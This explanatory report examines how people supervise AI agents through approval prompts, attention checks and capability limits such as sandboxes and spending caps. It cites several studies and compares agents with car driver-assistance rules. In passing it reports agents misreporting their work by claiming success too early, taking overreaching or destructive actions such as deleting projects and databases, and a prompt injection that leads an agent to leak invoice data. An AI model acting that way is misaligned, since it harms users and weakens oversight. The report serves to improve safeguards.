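62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Some of this is sensible, because letting the agent run a code formatter without asking adds little risk, and an agent confined to a disposable copy of a project can do limited damage.

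OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, long offered a similar choice between a default mode that needed frequent human approval and a Full Access mode that removed the interruptions "at the expense of oversight" (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). With OpenAI's new automated reviewer, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in the manual mode. This suggests that users had been facing a large number of requests, but it doesn't show how many they read.

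### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested whether people read approval prompts by showing 1,053 professional testers one they should refuse. It hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

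Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points either way. The decline over the session is less certain. It looks like the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment did not measure how any one person's attention changed. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous command, or how many testers saw it late in the session.

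A larger problem is that the testers were not working on their own projects. Someone who approves the deletion of files in a test environment may have read and understood the command but not cared. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment. A developer responsible for a live database might do considerably better than 13.6%.

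Other features of the test probably made the testers perform better than ordinary users would. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than the plausible mistakes agents usually make.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the poor human score when it made its automated reviewer the default for most individual and team subscribers, and used the score to help justify the change. The vendor's role offers some protection against bias, but the announcement does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious they were. The exact percentage is less reliable than the broad finding that most testers let the command through.

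### Supervisors who did better

People caught far more in an independent experiment with different conditions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

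Thirty-four of the participants had to allow or refuse every action, and they blocked 60% of the overreach. Much of what they let through was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Thirty of the 34 allowed this call, and many real users might welcome it. Excluding that call, they blocked 68%.

Several conditions helped the participants. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient. Supervising was their only task, and it took them about 11 minutes. They should have refused more than a third of the actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single bad command among dozens of ordinary ones. Research on rare targets and complacency would predict better detection under such conditions.

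Another 35 participants first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts, compared with 18 for the other group, but approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. Counting the actions their "never" rules stopped, they blocked only 40% of the overreach. Something besides the number of prompts therefore also makes people careless. The comparison is imperfect, because Yan recruited some of this group later and did not assign them at random.

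### What developers say they do

Developers' own accounts also suggest that they read permission requests selectively. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a reasonable way to use limited attention. One interviewee thought careful approval defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

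Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, from installing software to reading secret files. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, the share was 61%, not statistically different from the share among the other developers. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

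Developers who knew about the risks were no more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because they suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. This does not show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

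Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own habits. People may not notice approvals they give without thinking, so the true rates could be higher.

### Abandoning supervision or changing its form

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 on how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn is the work an agent does in response to one message.

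Anthropic interpreted these figures as a change in how users oversee agents, though they could also mean that users gradually abandon oversight. In its view, new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work, watch the outcomes, and step in when something goes wrong.

The rise in auto-approval is weak evidence for either reading. Manual approval was the default, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own report, acknowledges that part of the rise may come from users changing that setting to suit their preferences. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have liked autonomy from the beginning.

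The interruptions fit Anthropic's reading better, because people who had stopped watching should interrupt less. But experienced users may also set longer tasks, with more actions per turn and so more occasions to interrupt. In that case, the rate per action could have fallen while the rate per turn rose. A count of interruptions also doesn't show whether the user stopped the agent before or after it did any harm.

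Independent records show that users still respond to agents' results. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In Claude Code, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They pushed back about as often in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that was kept.

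Users may still miss problems that are not visible. A program with a security hole usually runs normally, so a user who checks only whether it runs has no reason to object. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all of the code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it, though the projects and developers may have differed in other ways.

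*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done, drawn partly from an earlier release of the same logs. In 90.5% of them, the result was wasted effort or lost trust, with no irreversible damage. This is reassuring only about mistakes that developers noticed, because the study counted only episodes that included a complaint. In 23% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early, so someone who judges the outcome by the agent's closing message will sometimes be misled.

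### How well people check finished work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested outcome-watching more directly in a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks to complete with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automated checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

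Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although finding and fixing a defect would itself take time.

Participants seemed to pay more attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty. Showing participants how their first three programs had really performed may have had a larger effect. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice could also explain some of that increase.

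Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. This is some evidence against the idea that experienced users have learned to supervise better, though 36 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

The table compares the three experiments.

| Experiment | Supervisors | What they had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
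|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A dangerous command in an approval prompt | Once per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 Python users | A hidden defect in finished code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry, asked about every action | An action beyond the user's request | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |

The errors differed in kind and difficulty, so the shares are not a ranking of the methods. Real errors by agents are probably rarer than those in the last two experiments, which would make them easier to miss.

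### Data that would separate the two readings

Approval and interruption counts cannot show whether users have stopped supervising or are supervising differently. A better study would follow the same people as they switch from manual approval to auto-approval. It would record what they inspect, such as the changes they open and the tests they run, and how long each error lasts before they intervene. It would also need an independent way to find errors they never mention.

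If users have moved to watching outcomes, inspection of finished work should increase as approvals become automatic, interruptions should occur mostly around real mistakes, and the share of errors left in the final product should not grow. If they have abandoned oversight, inspection should fall and errors should go unnoticed for longer. Companies that make agents already have much of the data needed to test this.

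The closest existing evidence is mixed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not report using more safeguards, and they tended to scrutinize actions less when prompted to approve them. That counts against the idea that they deliberately replace scrutiny of individual actions with other safeguards. But 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. For now, the most plausible account is that users still supervise agents, mainly by reacting to problems they can see.

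### Losses that supervision did not prevent

Reacting to visible problems works only if the damage can be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking users' files, or of flaws that would let agents do so. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, but 40% of the losses with a known outcome were unrecoverable.

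Weak review by the user was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge (some reports involved both). In one case, a Cursor user turned off file-deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but even an attentive user cannot judge it because the prompt does not show what the script contains.

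The software around the agent contributed to more of the reported incidents, 218, and the model's own mistakes contributed to 168. Weak supervision was therefore often one of several failures. Public reports also overrepresent dramatic losses and don't show how many sessions went well.

Closer supervision could have saved Alexey Grigorev's database, since the agent had advised against his plan. In the 2025 Replit deletion, even a more watchful user might have had no chance to refuse, because no approval step was enforced.

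Even a working approval step does not prevent all harm. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Flagged sessions are not typical, so the rate across all sessions must be much lower.

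## Attention checks for people supervising AI agents

A click on "allow", like torque on a steering wheel, shows that somebody is there, but not that they have read or understood the request. A webcam could check whether a user's eyes were on the approval prompt, as a gaze camera does in a car, but a user can look at a command without knowing what it will delete. But an agent can usually wait for an answer, so its makers can test whether the user understands the request as well as whether they are present.

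### Presence checks

The simplest check pauses the agent when the user leaves. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a "watch mode" for Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. On certain sites where mistakes could be serious, such as email, watch mode paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or moved to another page. OpenAI's *o3 CUA System Card*, which covers a later version of Operator, lists watch mode as protection against the agent's own mistakes and against prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in an email tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions.

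Watch mode detected only that the page was open and the user was active. Someone who moved the mouse now and then while reading their phone would probably have passed, much as Tesla drivers got past the torque sensor by nudging the wheel. OpenAI's card doesn't include a figure for how many mistakes watch mode prevented.

OpenAI kept the idea in Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent would pause on sites such as those of financial institutions to make sure the user was watching. In Ars Technica's *We let OpenAI's "Agent Mode" surf the web for us*, a reviewer asked Atlas to collect contact details from a week of email, and Atlas warned that it would work only while the tab was in view. The reviewer wrote that this "kind of ruined the point", because the reviewer had wanted to do something else in the meantime.

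For tasks in its cloud browser, OpenAI has replaced continuous watching with requests to the user at particular moments. The agent that absorbed Operator and kept watch mode is no longer available, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working. Later that month, OpenAI let its cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, sign in to users' accounts. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task can continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, but it pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or confirmation of a consequential action such as a payment.

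### Planted test items

Airports use threat image projection to measure how well screeners detect threats. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fake. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One Year Later*, trace the principle to work on radar monitors and industrial inspectors in the 1960s. People miss more targets when targets are rare, as real bombs are, so the fakes should also reduce misses by making targets more common.

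In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the fakes also did better in the covert tests, and their odds of catching the real item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in score.

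However, the scores overstated how well screeners detected real items, because screeners caught a larger share of the fakes. Buser and colleagues cite earlier findings that about a third of such fake images look unrealistic and that screeners sometimes recognise them. Hit rates rose over the four years, but it was unclear from the data whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had only grown familiar with the stored images. Screeners who learn from the feedback that a bag contains no fake may also wrongly assume that it is safe.

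The maker of an agent could plant fake commands in the same way. Anthropic did this once to each of 1,053 testers, but in a one-off study, not as a feature of Claude Code. A permanent version would need fakes that fit each user's project, because a command to delete a folder that doesn't exist is easy to recognise as a test. It would also have to count how often users refuse harmless commands, since someone who refused everything would catch every fake. Airports can require their staff to accept such tests, but a software company's customers may resent a tool that shows them false requests.

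### How many test items it takes

Chance limits what a few planted items can reveal about one person. If a supervisor catches a share c of n items, the standard error of that score, which is the typical size of its random error, is

standard error = √(c(1−c)/n)

If a supervisor catches 16 of 20 test items, the standard error of their detection rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 98%. If a company set the pass mark at 14 out of 20, about 9% of supervisors who really catch 80% of such items would fail, and a quarter of those who catch only 60% would pass.

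Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. A tool that planted one item per user each working day would take about a month to reach the 20 items above. Reducing the standard error of one user's detection rate to 4 points would take 100 working days, and 2 points would take 400. But with 10,000 users, the tool would collect 10,000 items in a single day, and the standard error of their average detection rate would be 0.4 points.

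The airport data lead to a similar conclusion. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. To reach 0.7, which they consider enough for a first indication, a screener had to see 125 fakes on average. When a score has consequences for the person, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 fakes, and ideally more than 0.9, which took 481. The average screener saw 345 in six months. By the last half-year, scores had bunched near the top, so reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 fakes, more than any screener saw. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already advised pooling large amounts of data for this reason.

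Planted items are therefore better suited to measuring a whole user base, or comparing two versions of a prompt, than to certifying individuals. An average catch rate of 80% could mean that every user catches four fakes in five, or that a fifth of users never look and the rest catch every fake. Testing each person once cannot distinguish these cases, but testing many users a few times each could. If the fakes are easier to spot than the agent's real mistakes, the measured rate will be too high, and a larger sample will not correct it.

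### Prompts that demand thought

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. For an agent, it might require the user to state what a command will do before allowing it, or to edit a plan before the agent carries it out.

In the best-known experiment, from Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion with a simple explanation, while others had to take an extra step, such as waiting for the suggestion, which gave them time to form their own answer. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

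| | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when they saw bad advice. They barely changed overall accuracy, which suggests that people also rejected a few more good suggestions. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked or trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. A company that chose its prompts based on user preference might therefore choose less effective ones.

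Results for plans are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate flaw. Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, and some had to do both. The rest only had to click "Proceed".

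No version did reliably better than the "Proceed" button. People who identified assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than those who answered the what-if question, although participants found the what-if question more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise worked best, but after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of an accurate verdict with that exercise were less than half those with the button. The study gives little reason to add such questions to an agent.

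Another approach is for the permission prompt to explain the consequences of an action, so the user has less to work out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file and ask permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so even a careful reader of the prompt has no reason to refuse.

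Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
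| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Approvals dropped further, from 33% to 24%, when the information was better organised, but with 20 people per group this could be due to chance. Neither of the last two prompts worked well in the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests of this kind with each prompt.

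Software also has to work out the consequence before the prompt can show it. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 89% of violations, so users would have had no warning about the rest. Real users also see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, and they may stop reading longer prompts just as they stop reading short ones. At 33 seconds each, 100 of the longer prompts a day would take 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for prompts with the short description.

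These forcing questions and consequence statements are still laboratory designs, but one form of editing is already in use. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for simple confirmation or hand control to a person who needs to change an action's details or add context before it runs.

### Fewer and better-placed prompts

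Users who find a check too demanding can often abandon it just by changing a setting. Zhong and colleagues attribute some users' choice of "YOLO mode" to the prospect of answering hundreds of prompts per session. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's business customers, permission fatigue was pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely. A stricter prompt can therefore make supervision worse overall if enough users respond by bypassing it.

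This is an argument for treating attention as a limited budget and spending it on the actions that matter most. The share of dangerous actions that a supervisor stops is

share stopped = share that trigger a prompt × detection rate

Suppose a tool asks about every action, and its user, worn down by 200 prompts, catches 30% of the dangerous ones. If the tool asked about only 20 actions, including 80% of the dangerous ones, and the user caught 75% of those, the user would catch 60% of all dangerous actions, twice as many as before. As this invented example shows, cutting prompts helps only if the user's improved detection more than makes up for the dangerous actions the tool no longer asks about.

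Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this trade-off in a simulation with 125 agent actions. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity C. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%:

reliability after ℓ reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer fell to 50% by the 50th review and 20% by the 65th. Asking about all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about only the 64% that software rated riskiest let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy was to ask about 72% of actions, which let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when asking about every action.

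As Turan acknowledges, no people took part, and this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer also never recovers after a break. About two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation needed approval, which left few harmless prompts to cut, so the best share of actions to ask about would probably be much lower in ordinary use.

The available evidence from people is less favourable. In Yan's experiment, participants who set standing rules saw fewer prompts but let more overreach through. Of the 148 actions that exceeded the user's request and still ran, users had approved 133, and only 15 had run automatically. The approval rate was higher among participants with standing rules for all seven kinds of overreach, so an unusual mix of prompts doesn't explain the result. One possible reason is that people who chose "never" for a type of action saw no prompts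 about it, so more permissive participants answered those prompts.

Companies have nevertheless adopted this design more readily than the others. Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. In their own responses, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. OpenAI's cloud browser asks before it takes consequential actions. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* notes that, by default, the browser also asks before visiting a new website. Users can instead let software approve sites that seem safe or, against OpenAI's advice, allow every site.

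A tool that asks users to confirm consequential actions has to recognise which actions those are. When OpenAI tested Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, Operator made 13 errors. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking for confirmation cut the risk by about 90%. In the supporting test, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the times it should have, but the test did not measure how often users then noticed a mistake. If users had noticed half of the mistakes when asked, 46% would have been stopped.

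A tool could also adjust its prompts to the user's state. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking how acceptance rates shift with fatigue, moving people between tasks, and barring anyone who benefits from an agent's output from approving it. Most of these measures would suit a company with several reviewers better than someone working alone. Acceptance rates are as ambiguous here as they are for Claude Code.

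The same ambiguity is a problem for tools that use past approvals to decide which actions they can stop asking about. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure instead of growing trust. A tool that treated such approvals as a preference would stop asking about actions its user had been approving without reading.

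## Limiting what a system may do when supervision is weak

Attention checks try to raise the share of errors that a supervisor catches. Designers can also assume that nobody is watching, and limit the damage each error does:

expected harm = uncaught errors × average harm per error

A capability gate is a built-in limit on where, when or how far a system will act, such as a $100 cap on every payment. If an agent makes two payment errors a year that its user misses, and each could cost $5,000, the cap cuts the possible loss from $10,000 to $200, even if the user never reads an approval prompt. The cap works only if software or a bank enforces it. In the Replit and OpenClaw incidents, users had only told the model to wait for approval.

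### Roads, speeds and brakes

Ford's BlueCruise has restrictions that are strict in some respects and loose in others. Hands-free mode works only in what Ford calls Blue Zones, which are limited-access highways with detailed maps, suitable lane widths and no sharp curves. The car enforces this limit by comparing its position with the map, a technique known as geofencing, so the limit applies even if the driver hasn't read the manual. The NTSB praised Ford for this restriction.

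Hands-required mode works on most roads with adequate lane markings, at up to 113 mph. If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past the 80 mph limit, the car switches to hands-required mode and keeps steering. At 113 mph a car has twice the kinetic energy it has at 80 mph and needs about twice the distance to brake. Keeping hands on the wheel may help the driver react, but it doesn't shorten the braking distance. The NTSB called the higher limit "clearly excessive" because it is well beyond what emergency braking can be expected to handle.

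BlueCruise also has an optional feature that follows posted speed limits, which drivers can set to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. It was evidently off in the Philadelphia crash, where the Ford was going about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. At its loosest setting, the feature would have allowed 65 mph, at which a car has about twice the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph. A lower speed limit in a work zone does not by itself restrict BlueCruise, though closed or narrowed lanes usually do. The NTSB suggested that the car could reduce how far over the limit drivers can set the feature in work zones.

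Drivers can use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, though the braking comes back on the next time the car starts. Requiring drivers to keep it on would not have changed either 2024 crash, since it was on in both cars and did nothing. A lower speed limit might have helped more. The NTSB found that at 45 mph the Philadelphia car's collision systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact.

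### Leaving the limits to the driver

Other makers have left drivers to decide whether a road falls within the operational design domain, as Tesla did with Autopilot in the crashes the NTSB investigated between 2016 and 2019. The technology to enforce this limit was available. NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) pointed out that Level 2 cars could already determine their location and the type of road they were on.

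When the board asked NHTSA for a way to verify that carmakers used this ability to restrict their systems, the agency replied that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method".

### UN Regulation 171

Many countries outside the United States approve new car models under shared United Nations rules. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers Level 2 systems and took effect in September 2024. Its introduction warns that better systems encourage overreliance, so carmakers must take "effective measures" against reasonably foreseeable misuse. The table compares some of its limits with those in the two 2022 Fords.

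| | UN Regulation 171 | The 2022 Fords |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the design domain | Car must try to detect this, stop assisting and tell the driver | Enforced by map in hands-free mode; few road limits in hands-required mode |
| Top speed with assistance | The highest speed limit in the country | 80 mph hands-free, 113 mph hands-required |
| Speed limit drops | Car adopts the new limit, though the maker may let the driver refuse | Car slows only if the driver has turned on the optional feature |
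| Preset margin over the limit | Not allowed | Up to 20 mph |
| Emergency braking | Must be fitted, and working before assistance starts | Driver can switch it off |

The regulation also restricts what the car may do when the driver is inattentive or cannot be monitored. Assistance can start only if the car can monitor the driver. The car may not begin a lane change while it is warning an inattentive driver, and it must stay in its lane if it temporarily cannot detect where the driver is looking. A car with a blocked camera may therefore do less, which seems safer than assuming its driver is attentive.

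One weakness is that the carmaker defines the design domain, so a maker that declares its system fit for city streets doesn't have to geofence it to highways, though it must satisfy the approval authority. Drivers can also still choose a speed above the local limit or press the accelerator. The attention rules are close to Ford's. A car may wait five seconds before warning a driver who looks away, and a glance back of 0.2 seconds can be enough for the driver to count as attentive. Unlike Ford's, these rules require some way of dealing with repeated short glances.

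### Limits on what an agent can reach

In May 2026 Anthropic described a similar principle for its agents, which is to limit what an agent can do rather than supervise what it does. The main tool is a sandbox, an environment where the operating system blocks access to files and network addresses outside a set boundary. The sandbox restricts even commands that the user has carelessly approved. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxes range from restrictions on a single command to a separate virtual machine, and matter most when the agent runs unattended.

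Scoped credentials are logins or keys that give access only to what a task requires. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's point that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox that never held them. Scoped credentials also limit the damage from honest mistakes. If the PocketOS agent's key had not allowed it to delete backups, the company would still have had them to restore.

Spending limits need a cap on the total as well as on each payment, because a hundred payments of $50 cost as much as one of $5,000. The bank or card issuer should enforce both caps, since an agent that can edit its own limits could raise them.

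Other gates make errors recoverable. An agent can start in a read-only mode and propose changes before making any. It can also stage its work, such as by saving an email as a draft or changing a copy of a website that a person later publishes. Designers can delay actions that cannot be undone, but what happens when the delay ends matters more than its length. If the action then goes ahead, the delay protects only users who look in time. Cancelling the action instead also protects absent users, but leaves some useful work undone.

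Even a strict boundary cannot prevent failures that occur through the access it permits. If an agent may send data to an approved service, the boundary will not stop it from sending the wrong data there. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network paths led Anthropic to revise its designs.

### How Claude Code sorts actions

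Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code describes a permission system that applies these ideas. In manual mode, the user approves most actions. Interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, where an automated reviewer judges many of those actions instead.

| Action | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | Runs | Runs |
| Edit an ordinary file in the project | Asks | Runs |
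| Run a shell command that could change something | Asks | Goes to the automated reviewer |
| Change Claude Code's own settings files | Asks | Usually goes to the reviewer, even if the user has pre-approved it |
| Delete the user's home folder | Asks | Asks for two minutes, then refuses |
| Do something the user has put on a "deny" list | Refuses | Refuses |

Anthropic explains the main divisions by the harm each kind of action could do. Reading a file cannot change anything, and a developer can review edits to project files through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project could do more harm, so they need a check. The same command may need a check in one situation but not in another. One agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" deleted branches on a remote server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

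In the terminal, Claude Code refuses the deletion if the user doesn't respond to the prompt within two minutes. Pressing any key stops the countdown, so a user who is present has time to think. After three such prompts go unanswered, Claude Code refuses further deletions of this kind without asking, until the user sends a new message.

The list of forbidden actions is more dependable than an instruction in conversation. Auto mode's reviewer follows a request such as "don't push", but it finds the request by rereading the conversation, so the request can be lost if the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users who want a firm guarantee to add a deny rule.

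The check on deletions covers two standard delete commands but not other commands that delete files, and it can miss some ways of writing the two it covers. A sandbox can stop a command from changing files outside its boundary without recognising the command. However, Claude Code's sandbox allows commands to delete the folder the agent is working in, so a backup is still necessary.

### An agent with access to email and payments

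Suppose a self-employed designer wants an agent to handle her email and pay her bills. She can set a gate for each action based on whether it can be undone and how much harm it could do. The gates and amounts below are invented for illustration.

| Action | Can she undo it? | Worst likely harm | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and search email | Nothing to undo | Private details could leak later | Allow, but hide password resets and security codes |
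| Write drafts, label or archive messages | Yes | Wasted time | Allow |
| Delete a message | Yes, for 30 days | A missed message | Allow 20 a day; never empty the bin |
| Reply to an existing contact without attachments | No | A wrong promise to a client | Hold for 15 minutes, then send |
| Write to a new address or attach a file | No | A stranger gets confidential work | Ask; no answer means no |
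| Pay a regular supplier | Sometimes | $300 a month | Allow, from a separate account holding $300 |
| Pay anyone else, or pay more | Rarely | Everything in the main account | Ask in the bank's own app; no answer means no |
| Forward all mail, change a supplier's bank details or raise a limit | Often too late | Lasting loss of control | Never |

Even read-only access to a user's email lets someone enter her other accounts through password-reset links, so the agent should not see messages that contain them. Payment prompts are better shown in the bank's app than in the agent's own window because the agent cannot change what the app displays.

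If a fraudster poses as her printing company and sends an invoice with new bank details, the agent cannot change the details it has on file and can only ask her to approve a payment to a new account. If she is busy and ignores the request, the agent sends no money. A genuine new supplier would also have to wait, and she might owe a late fee. She has accepted frequent delays and small fees to avoid a rare but large loss to fraud.

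The weakest gate is the 15-minute hold on replies, which does nothing if she isn't looking. It is acceptable only because most wrong replies do modest harm. Gates that check each action separately can also miss harm caused by a combination of actions, as in the invoice example by Hossain and colleagues. An agent might read a confidential message and then paste its contents into a permitted reply. She could require approval for every reply once the agent has read a message from a stranger, but that would bring back many of the prompts that the other gates removed.

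### Gates that depend on the supervisor's record

A system can also limit what it does based on how its supervisor has behaved. Under UN Regulation 171, a driver who shows prolonged inattention loses assistance until the car's next start, a milder penalty than Tesla's week-long suspension. At a minimum, this lockout must apply when the driver has more than once ignored the full series of warnings and the car has begun to stop by itself. The San Antonio driver looked up briefly after each alert, so this minimum would not have locked him out.

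When an agent runs into trouble, the usual response is to prompt the user more often. If Claude Code's reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. The pause depends on the agent's record, not the user's, and approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. If the user has been clicking through prompts without reading them, switching the agent to read-only mode would probably be safer, because extra prompts depend on the attention that was missing.

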